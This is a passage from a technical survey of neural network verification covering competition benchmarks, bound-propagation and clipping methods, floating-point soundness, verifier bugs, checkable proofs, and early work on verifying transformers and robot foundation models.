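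| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

In the table, every benchmark with open problems has hundreds or thousands of varying inputs. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of these are zero and only two inputs vary, so a tool can split the input ranges. A tool can also split the input ranges of the image generators in the cGAN benchmark, which have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

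The specifications for VGG-16, an apparent exception, range from letting a single pixel change to letting all 150,528 input values change. A single pixel can affect only nine of the 50,176 positions in the first layer, because each unit there receives a patch of three by three pixels. The rest of the layer is constant, so bound propagation has almost nothing to bound there. The effect spreads in later layers, but the single-pixel problem starts out far smaller than the parameter count suggests.

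Finding a counterexample depends less on network size than proving a property does, because it can be done by running the network, without computing bounds. A Collins Aerospace benchmark outside the main track has 1.2 million inputs, and four tools settled all six of its problems, always by finding a counterexample. Another benchmark contains traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are almost all +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of its 45 problems, but no tool proved any property.

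### Unstable neurons, training and selection

Two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Take a unit whose input z always lies between 1 and 3. It is always on, so its output is z. But the same output is also

$$z = 2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z)$$

which has two unstable units in place of one stable unit. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites networks to have this kind of effect, and the competition uses it to make old problems harder. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN left 49 of 220 problems in this benchmark open. It settled all 120 problems in the 2026 version, while SuperSimple, which never splits, settled 52.

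Training can push in the other direction. Certified training computes bounds over a ball around each training image and adjusts the weights to tighten them, which tends to leave fewer unstable units. The 60,000 robustness checks mentioned earlier cover six classifiers trained in this way, with 10,000 test images for each:

| Data set and radius | Network | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Out of time |
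|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

α,β-CROWN ran out of time less often on the networks trained for a radius of 8/255 than on those trained for 2/255, even though the ball was larger, probably because their training constrained them more strongly. That training also lowered their accuracy by about 26 percentage points. The table is also the closest the competition comes to a controlled test of network size. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts in one case, raised them by about 70% in another and made no difference in the third.

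Results depend on the choice of problems as much as on the networks. The competition uses 60 of these 60,000 checks, selected by how long they took, and 18 of the 60 had run out of time. α,β-CROWN therefore settled 95% of the full set but only 63% of the competition's selection, which also had shorter time limits. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed images that simple bound propagation can verify, so the share left unsettled would be smaller on ordinary images. The vision transformer benchmark leaves out those images too, along with images that a strong attack can break, so it has few false properties that could expose a faulty verifier. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 of its problems, while the next best tool managed 123.

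### Millions of cases from a few inputs

A network with few inputs can still require a long search. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN examined 142,293,985 cases for 40 problems on an earlier version of the Lyapunov benchmark, or about 3.6 million per problem. For the ACAS Xu networks, the total was about 7.2 million cases for 138 proofs. The Lyapunov condition is hard to verify because it must hold over a large region of states, with little margin near the target.

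Clip-and-Verify reduces the number of cases by reusing bounds that the tool has already computed. The earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), shows how. The task is to prove f(x) ≤ 1 for x between −1 and 2. With α = 0, the straight-line bound is

$$f(x) \le \tfrac{2}{3}(x + 1)$$

This bound climbs to 2 at x = 2, so it does not prove the property for the whole range. But it is at most 1 for every x up to 0.5, so the tool can cut off that part and continue with the range from 0.5 to 2. There the first unit is always on, and its output is exactly x. The second unit's output is at least x − 1, which is the lower line with α = 1. Therefore

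$$f(x) \le x - (x - 1) = 1$$

and the proof is complete without a split. Without clipping, the same kind of bound never got below 4/3, and the tool had to split.

Relaxed clipping, the version of the method that takes less work per case, only shrinks the input ranges. Complete clipping also uses the inequalities to tighten the limits of individual units. On the 40 Lyapunov problems, relaxed clipping cut the number of cases to 92 million, and complete clipping cut it to 5.3 million. The running time fell far less, from 99 seconds to 84, because each case took more work with complete clipping. On NN4Sys, complete clipping examined fewer cases than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long. The number of cases is therefore a rough measure of difficulty and can be a misleading measure of running time.

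Some stability proofs are much harder still. For one drone that moves in two dimensions, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days. With complete clipping, it finished in 22 hours after checking 1.1 billion cases. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged the region of states to certify, only complete clipping finished within three days, taking 29 hours.

### Where the progress has come from

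Graphics processors have made a large difference because they can bound thousands of cases at once. The top eight tools in 2026 all ran on a machine with one. PyRAT moved to such a machine between 2025 and 2026, and its total on NN4Sys rose from 40 to 163 of 194, although its developers also changed its methods. Part of the gain comes from algorithms designed for this hardware. Zhou and colleagues' clipping routine took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, even when limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar quality.

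In the worst case, however, a thousand times as much computing power lets a verifier handle only ten more unstable units, so a better bound can help more than a faster machine.

To measure the effect of better bounds, Zhou and colleagues ran three methods on the same problems and hardware. The methods were β-CROWN, from 2021; BICCOS, a 2024 method that derives cutting planes from cases already solved; and BICCOS with clipping. The last column gives the most properties that any tool could prove.

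| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL (CIFAR-10) | 20 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 144 | 157 |
| All four | 334 | 347 | 366 | 426 |

Over four years, better bounds closed about a third of the gap between β-CROWN and the upper limit. This is real progress, but the additional proofs are about networks of the same size.

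Training for verifiability probably has the strongest effect of the three. For the robot controller described earlier, it cut verification time by a factor of about 200. But it cannot help with a network that is already trained, and it makes image classifiers less accurate.

### The trend since 2020

Results from different years are hard to compare because the problems change. For example, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 problems in both 2025 and 2026, but one problem had a counterexample in 2025 and none did in 2026. The next table covers ACAS Xu, whose problems stay the same, and the recurring benchmarks of unchanged size that had more than one open problem in 2025.

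| Benchmark | Settled by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Settled by α,β-CROWN, 2026 | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| CIFAR-100 | 129 | 160 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 175 | 177 | 200 |
| CORA | 153 | 152 | 180 |
| Vision transformers | 125 | 123 | 200 |
| Simplified YOLO | 61 | 66 | 72 |
| Power flow | 63 | 68 | 69 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 36 | 45 |

Excluding ACAS Xu, the total rose from 749 to 782 of 966 problems, or from 78% to 81%. CIFAR-100 accounts for 31 of the 33 additional problems. The overall shares in the two competitions are not comparable, because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24.

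Earlier years offer even fewer fair comparisons. In 2021 the tool nnenum proved all 139 true properties in the ACAS Xu benchmark, which since then has shown only gains in speed. The CIFAR-100 benchmark had four networks in 2022, but its designers later kept only two medium-sized ones. VGG-16, added in 2022, was still the competition's largest network in 2026.

Given this record, tools will probably keep settling somewhat more problems about image classifiers with a few million parameters, and solve the easy ones faster. The record does not support a forecast about much larger networks, because no benchmark keeps the property fixed while the network grows by a large factor, so nobody can fit a curve to extrapolate from.

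Vibecheck is a reason to think the pace could change. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI system that writes software, and it came within 56 problems of the winner. AI has evidently made strong verifiers much easier to build. However, Vibecheck mostly combines known methods, so its success is weaker evidence that AI will soon find methods that scale better.

### The distance to frontier models

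The largest openly released language models have about a trillion parameters. How far verification is from them depends on the result one starts from:

- VGG-16 is about 7,000 times smaller. α,β-CROWN settled every problem about it, but some of those problems change only one pixel.
- The larger CIFAR-100 classifier is about 260,000 times smaller. Every pixel can change slightly, and a fifth of the selected problems remain open.
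- The larger vision transformer is about 13 million times smaller. Its design is the closest to that of a language model, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of the benchmark's 200 problems open.

The first ratio is the most favourable to verifiers but the least relevant, because no one would certify a language model by changing only one number in its input. The third compares similar architectures, but on problems selected to be hard. None of the three ratios measures how much faster verifiers would have to be. The computation required depends on how many units are unstable over the chosen inputs, and nobody has measured that number for a useful property of a frontier model.

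## Whether a certificate holds for the deployed program

A verifier analyses a network as a function over the real numbers, where sums are exact and their order makes no difference. The deployed program rounds its results because it uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier computes bounds that contain the network's exact output, while a practically sound one computes bounds that contain every output the deployed program can produce. A bug in the verifier can also make a certificate wrong.

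### A margin that changes sign

Single precision, a common format for neural networks, has 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. Suppose that a classifier's last layer computes the margin, the correct label's score minus its rival's, as

$$16{,}777{,}216 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216 - 0.5$$

The exact result is 0.5, which selects the correct label. A program that adds from left to right in single precision rounds the first sum back to 16,777,216. The next step gives 0 and the last gives −0.5, which selects the wrong label.

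| Arithmetic | Order | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | any | 0.5 |
| Single precision | as written | −0.5 |
| Single precision | the two large numbers first | 0.5 |
| Double precision | as written | 0.5 |

The order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next.

Careful rounding inside the verifier may not help. Interval arithmetic rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the written order, it places the margin between −0.5 and 1.5, a range that includes the wrong result. But if the verifier adds the two large numbers first, nothing needs rounding, so it gets exactly 0.5 and certifies a margin that another program computes as −0.5. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the deployed program's precision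 and order of operations, but that this guarantee fails in general when the order is unknown or varies.

### Verified networks that fail

Numbers this large are unusual in an ordinary network, but a tiny rounding error is enough to invalidate a certificate when the margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened test images until MIPVerify could only just certify them, then looked for a misclassified image inside the certified ball. They made 320 attempts, 64 for each of five ways the PyTorch library computes a convolution, and succeeded 82 times. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the successes.

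Those images were at the edge of what MIPVerify could certify, so the result doesn't show that certificates for ordinary images often fail. CROWN, an incomplete bound-propagation method, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds left a margin for error.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) instead exploited rounding in the verifier. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, they designed a network that causes numerical errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers call. The network fooled MIPVerify and two other tools, but not β-CROWN.

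*No Soundness in the Real World* exploits differences between deployments. On a graphics processor, one of its digit classifiers labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but 0.11% when they were processed one at a time. The team tested ten verifier configurations on four such networks, one sensitive to the precision of floating-point operations and three to their order. All ten configurations missed the fault in the precision-sensitive network and in the hardest of the order-sensitive ones, although the fault in the latter never appeared in any setting the team tried.

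These networks were built to deceive, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compares manipulated networks with ordinary ones. It uses a certifier that was itself formally verified and that computes in exact fractions. For three ordinary image classifiers, false certificates appeared only at radii of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

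Murray then altered the weights. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard radius, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a classifier of small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

Rounding is therefore mainly a concern for someone who receives a network from a supplier they don't trust. A developer who verifies an ordinary single-precision network has much less reason to worry, but a complete verifier leaves less margin for rounding errors than Murray's conservative certifier does. Lower precision also makes the errors larger. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at radii of 0.0004 to 0.009.

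### Verifying the rounded program

Murray's remedy is to add the rounding error to the condition for a certificate. The original certifier checks that

$$m(x) > L\varepsilon$$

where m is the margin and L limits how fast it can change. The new one requires the margin to exceed Lε by an extra amount, enough to cover the rounding error at every input in the ball. It takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. The extra requirement cost few certificates except on the colour photographs, and high-precision measurements of the network recovered most of those. The method is not complete, however, and it covers only fully connected networks with activation functions that need no rounding, such as the ReLU.

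Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network so that all weights and unit values are multiples of fixed steps. The program can then round away small errors and match the verifier exactly. In the extreme case, where each weight can take only two values, verification is both sound and complete.

Verifiers can also check the program's code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems. In their basic configurations, ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162 problems, while CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. Rounding evidently makes the usual verification problem much harder in practice, though it may leave the problem in the same complexity class.

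### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

A counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, but at the 2025 competition Kaulen and colleagues found some that violated a property on one machine and not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one requiring an exact violation on the organisers' machine and the other allowing a tolerance of 0.000001. The table shows how many answers they counted as incorrect under each rule.

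| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The more lenient rule raised the total from 62 to 495, because accepting a counterexample means rejecting every "proved" answer to the same problem. The number of accepted proofs fell by the same amount, 433. SobolBox, which is not sound, accounted for 382 of these. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the choice of rule only swapped fifth and sixth place in the ranking.

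Some of the rejected proofs may have been correct. Ladner and colleagues point out that a property that holds exactly can fail once the organisers allow a tolerance. Under the new rule for 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample overrides other tools' proofs. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets full points but the proofs stand, so two opposite answers can both score. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run is also rounded, so its result on a borderline case may not hold elsewhere.

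### Bugs in the verifiers

The competition checks a "proved" answer mainly by seeing whether another tool finds a counterexample. This check misses an unsound proof when no tool finds one. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark, but these later turned out to be unsound.

*SoundnessBench* tests for such errors with 206 counterexamples planted in 26 small networks. Strong attacks found none of them. On two networks where the team measured it, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input was less than 0.001. The original benchmark also includes problems without a planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume that every property is false. In the 2025 competition's version, every property was false, so any "proved" answer was an error, but developers knew this in advance. In the 2026 version, only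 some of the problems have planted counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN "proved" ten of the false properties when splitting on units. All ten involved average pooling, a kind of layer that averages small patches of its input. The cause was a software library that assumed the patches sit exactly side by side. NeuralSAT uses the same library and made the same ten errors, so agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence. The developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 false properties. Its developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

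No tool failed on the plain ReLU networks in the benchmark. This is reassuring, but the benchmark can't rule out other bugs. Bugs that produce false counterexamples are easier to catch. At the 2026 competition, Agate had 955 answers rejected, partly because a last-minute error corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A mature verifier is too large and complex to verify directly. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) describes the alternative, in which the verifier writes out a proof of each answer and a much simpler program checks it. For Marabou, this proof is a tree of case splits with a list of numbers at the end of each branch. The numbers are multipliers from Farkas's lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding the results gives an obvious falsehood.

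For example, to prove f(x) ≤ 1 for the earlier network, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the verifier assumes a counterexample, h₁ − h₂ > 1, and splits on the first unit.

If the unit is off, then −h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0. Adding these to the assumption gives

$$(h_1 - h_2) - h_1 + h_2 > 1, \quad\text{so}\quad 0 > 1$$

If the unit is on, then x − h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ − x ≥ −1. Adding these gives

$$(h_1 - h_2) + (x - h_1) + (h_2 - x) > 1 + 0 - 1, \quad\text{so}\quad 0 > 0$$

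Both cases are impossible, so there is no counterexample. The multipliers here are all 1, but in a larger network they are usually fractions. The checker can confirm without searching that the two cases cover every possibility, that each inequality follows from the network or the case, and that the sum is impossible.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking one such list takes time proportional to the size of the constraints and the numbers. If the check uses exact fractions, its result doesn't depend on any solver's numerical tolerance. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) extends this to the limits a verifier derives along the way, giving each its own certificate. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls these limits bound-tightening lemmas, and Marabou's proofs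 include them.

The main drawback is size. A proof grows with the number of splits, so recording it can take a lot of memory even for a small network, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains. The drone stability proof, with 1.1 billion cases, would require a very large tree.

The checker has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker built into Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect it. Desmartin and colleagues later built a version in the theorem prover Imandra, where they could use exact arithmetic and prove the checker correct. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

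*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a solver for logical formulas and writes the proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an independent program can check. It produces valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. Only a handful of verifiers produce proofs, and the fastest competition tools use rounded arithmetic, which doesn't directly yield exact proofs.

### What still has to be trusted

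If a proof has been checked, users don't have to trust the verifier, but they still have to trust the checker, the specification, the translation of the network file into constraints, and the code around the network. In one of Komendantskaya's examples, a network controls a car that follows another, using distances and speeds scaled to between −1 and 1. If the deployed program scales them differently from the specification, a correct proof about the network doesn't guarantee that the car keeps its distance. Komendantskaya therefore divides the proof into three steps, which cover the network, the network together with this scaling, and the whole program.

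A checked proof of the certifier also does not rule out errors from rounding in the deployed network. The certifier in Murray's experiments was proved correct and made no rounding errors of its own, but it issued false certificates because the networks ran in floating-point arithmetic. Murray's new method accounts for this rounding. Its theory has been checked in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies the theory is unverified.

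## Language models and other foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data that people adapt to many tasks. Examples include language models and models that steer robots from camera images and written instructions. Almost all are transformers. Researchers have verified small transformers, small networks attached to large ones, and the probabilities of short outputs. None of these results covers a full-size language model on open-ended text.

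### What changes with a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Its layers mix information between tokens through attention. For each token, a layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, and the output at position n is

$$h_n = \sum_{i \le n} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,q_n \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j \le n} e^{\,q_n \cdot k_j}}$$

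The formula for the weights w, called softmax, makes them positive and makes them add up to 1.

Attention is not piecewise linear, because the score q·k multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and softmax uses exponentials. With two scores, softmax is a sigmoid of their difference, so transformers have the same difficulties as sigmoid networks. Splitting may never end, and whether any algorithm can decide every property is an open question.

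Text is also discrete. A model represents "cat" and "car" as lists of numbers, and the points between those lists do not correspond to any word. A verifier can check either a finite set of texts or a continuous region that also contains points no text produces. Texts vary in length too, and a proof for texts of 20 tokens does not cover texts of 21.

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. A program samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a token zero probability, so a program that samples from all tokens can produce any text. The specification "never writes this sentence" is therefore false for every such system. A useful specification has to limit the sentence's probability or restrict sampling to the most likely tokens.

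The hardest gap to close is the lack of an agreed formula for "gives no harmful advice". A designer could use a second network to classify the model's answers and verify that it always labels them "harmless". Because this classifier can mislabel some answers, the certificate would not show that every answer is harmless.

### Bounds for attention

Bound propagation can still enclose attention between straight lines. For two numbers x and y between −1 and 1, multiplying out (1 − x)(1 − y) ≥ 0 and (1 + x)(1 + y) ≥ 0 gives two lower bounds on their product, and any mixture of the two is also valid:

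$$xy \;\ge\; \lambda(x + y) - 1, \qquad -1 \le \lambda \le 1$$

A tool can tune λ much as α,β-CROWN tunes α for a ReLU. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods, one that interpolates between known linear bounds and one that takes tangents to quadratic bounds. Both proved robustness in many cases where earlier methods failed, and their bounds were tighter by a margin that grew with network depth. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also constructs tighter bounds for these products.

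Softmax needs its own treatment. Suppose that three tokens have the values 3, 1 and 0, and that the exponential of each score lies between 1 and 2. Call these exponentials a, b and c. The output is

$$\frac{3a + b}{a + b + c}$$

No single weight can exceed 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, so bounding the weights separately gives a maximum of 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2. The true maximum is 1.75, at a = 2 and b = c = 1. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that the maximum always occurs with every score at one end of its range. After sorting the tokens by value, a verifier only has to try each cutoff, setting the scores of the tokens above it to their highest and the rest to their lowest. That leaves about n candidates for n tokens instead of 2ⁿ. They also prove that no tighter bound follows from the ranges of the scores alone, so tightening it requires tracking how the scores depend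 on each other and on the values. Their tests used small attention models that classify digits, clothing and colour photographs.

All these bounds are incomplete. One exact approach replaces softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative that can give a token zero weight. Attention still multiplies variables together, so verification becomes a mixed-integer problem with quadratic constraints, which is harder to solve than one with only linear constraints.

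The vision transformers in the annual competition show what the tools can currently handle. The two networks, unchanged since 2025, have about 70,000 parameters, three attention heads, and two or three layers. They divide a picture into 4 or 16 patches, which serve as tokens, while a language model may attend to many thousands of tokens. Transformers usually also rescale each token's numbers by their own spread, which is another nonlinear step. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers simplified the networks by replacing this step with a rescaling that is fixed after training. The networks classify only 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly. Despite the networks' small size and simpler design, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the selected problems unresolved with changes of one brightness level per pixel.

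### Boxes around paraphrases

The safeNLP benchmark avoids attention layers by verifying only the small classifier that comes after a language model. For each sentence in the target class, such as "Are you a robot?", the designers generate variants by altering characters and words and having a language model rephrase it. The encoder Sentence-BERT turns the variants into points in a 30-dimensional space. The input set is the smallest box that contains all the points from one sentence, and the classifier must give the target label to every point in the box.

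In 2026, two tools settled all 1,080 boxes, producing 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The designers had trained the classifiers to resist attacks inside such boxes, but the basic tool SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples with a simple attack.

This construction does not ensure that a box holds only sentences with the same meaning. In two dimensions, a box around paraphrases at (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which combine one coordinate from each. A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners, and a few dozen paraphrases can be near very few of them. Most points in the box probably correspond to no sentence, so the 662 counterexamples do not show that the classifiers mislabel 662 sentences.

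A proof can also mislead if the box around "Are you a robot?" contains the point for "Are you selling a robot?", because the certificate then guarantees that the classifier mislabels the second question. A paraphrase that the designers did not generate may also fall outside the box, where the guarantee does not apply. Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, call this mismatch between geometry and meaning the embedding gap. One can test for it by encoding many sentences with other meanings and checking whether any land in a box, though a box that passes may still contain such sentences that were not tested.

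### A small verified part in a large robot model

Robots are a better place to attach a small network, because some of their safety rules concern distances that a sensor can measure. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a robot's controller into two networks. The first, a foundation model, summarises the camera image and the instruction as 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The second, which has two layers of 32 units, chooses the action from this summary and the safety sensors' readings.

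A typical rule is that the robot must not drive forwards when its laser scanner detects something close ahead. The rule has to hold for every possible summary, even if the foundation model misperceives something or makes it up. The verifier marks the parts of the small network's input range where the rules hold. Everywhere else, a program called a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

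| Simulated task | Input range certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% |
| Indoor, ready-made robot model | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% |

With the shield, there were no violations in any task. Over 18 runs on a physical robot, the shield reduced the share of runs with collisions from 27.8% to zero, and the success rate stayed at 61.1%.

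The certificate is probabilistic. In the simulated tasks, the target is 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. That share is measured by volume, so a robot that spends much of its time in the unsafe part could break the rules more than 0.5% of the time. Corsi and colleagues also say that their method cannot express the rule "do not put a glass near the edge of a table". Only the foundation model, which nobody has verified, can recognise the glass.

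### Probabilities of short outputs

One can also prove properties of a language model's output for a fixed prompt. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this by building a tree of possible continuations. At each step, the paper's tool, LLMChecker, keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a maximum, and puts everything else into a single end state. A probabilistic model checker, which computes exact probabilities in systems with random steps, then calculates the probability of reaching, for example, a text in the tree with more male than female terms.

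The user chooses the threshold. At 90%, the language model Gemma needs about three tokens per step on average. But if every step keeps exactly 90%, ten steps keep only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the total probability. A result of zero then means that the true probability is between 0 and 65%. A higher threshold narrows this range but makes the tree grow faster. With three tokens per step, the tree contains 59,049 texts of ten tokens or about 3.5 billion texts of 20. The result applies to only one prompt, and a reworded prompt requires a new tree. In the paper's experiments, replacing a word with a synonym could change the probabilities considerably.

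### Automata and programs in place of the transformer

Another idea is to replace the transformer with a simpler machine that existing tools can analyse. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) start with a single-layer transformer. Its attention formula is a ratio of two sums. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a memory, can keep both sums as running totals. They then approximate this network by a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that assigns a number to each text.

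The running totals depend on the query of the last token. In a single layer without positional information, that query depends only on the token itself, so one set of totals per vocabulary entry is enough. In a deeper layer, the query depends on the whole preceding text, so the construction no longer works. The approximation also requires a table with a row for every text up to a chosen length, which means 2.5 billion rows for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of only two.

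Agarwal and colleagues add a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as an automaton's. They measure the difference by adding up, over all texts, the gap between the two probabilities. A model that differs by 0.01 from a perfectly safe automaton could still produce a dangerous text once in 200 runs.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. C-RASP programs count how often something has happened so far in a text and compare the counts. To recognise balanced brackets, for example, a program checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into a language for embedded systems that has mature model checkers,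 and can then check whether two programs accept the same texts. Learning a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds per benchmark.

Some methods learn a C-RASP program from examples of the task, without looking inside a trained transformer. Existing methods for translating transformers into C-RASP work only for idealised ones. A proof about the program therefore applies to a real model only if someone also proves that the program and the model agree.

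### Proofs from an understanding of the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained network performs. In their 2024 paper *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used it to shorten proofs about transformers with one attention layer, trained to return the largest number in a short list. Each proof establishes a lower limit on a transformer's accuracy over all possible lists.

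The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but takes nearly 17 million runs for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works, roughly that attention favours the largest number and the rest of the network copies it. The prover then only has to bound how far the weights deviate from this explanation. In tests of 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models, shorter proofs required more understanding of the model and usually gave weaker bounds on accuracy, while more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

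The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation did not cover. A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way, and the resulting errors compound from step to step. A larger model would therefore need an explanation of nearly everything that affects the property. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in a December 2026 update on its priorities that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. It shifted its focus to work that can improve safety within 18 months, such as tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools can help a monitor even if they are incomplete, but a compact proof has to bound the effect of everything they miss. The update makes compact proofs for large models less likely in the near future, though it does not rule them out.

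### Which questions are undecidable

A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. C-RASP can be used to show how undecidable questions arise for transformers. The bracket program keeps one counter, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a machine with two such counters and a finite list of instructions can imitate any computer program. A C-RASP program can read a text as a log of such a machine's steps, checking that each step follows from the one before and that the counts are zero wherever the log records them as zero. It accepts exactly those logs that are correct and end with the machine stopping. An algorithm that could decide whether any given C-RASP program accepts at least one text could therefore also decide whether any given computer program ever stops,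 and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied the same question for transformers that read a whole text and return a verdict, in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, published in 2025. The answer depends on the length of the text and the precision of the arithmetic:

| Length of text | Arithmetic | Can an algorithm always decide whether some text gets a given verdict? |
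|---|---|---|
| unlimited | exact | no |
| unlimited | fixed number of digits | yes, but it can take exponential time or longer |
| limited | any that a computer can evaluate | yes, by trying every text |

Fixed precision helps because rounded attention can extract only a limited amount of information from a long text.

Jiang and colleagues note that transformers can imitate any computer program if they can write out unlimited intermediate steps before they answer. No algorithm can therefore always decide whether such a model will ever write a particular word, even when the prompt is fixed.

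Deployed language models have a maximum text length and fixed precision, so questions about a single run are decidable. This is little help in practice because there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier that can only run the model has to try essentially all of them in the worst case. A verifier that also uses the weights could rule out many texts at once, as branch and bound does for images, but it would need bounds on attention that stay tight through many layers.

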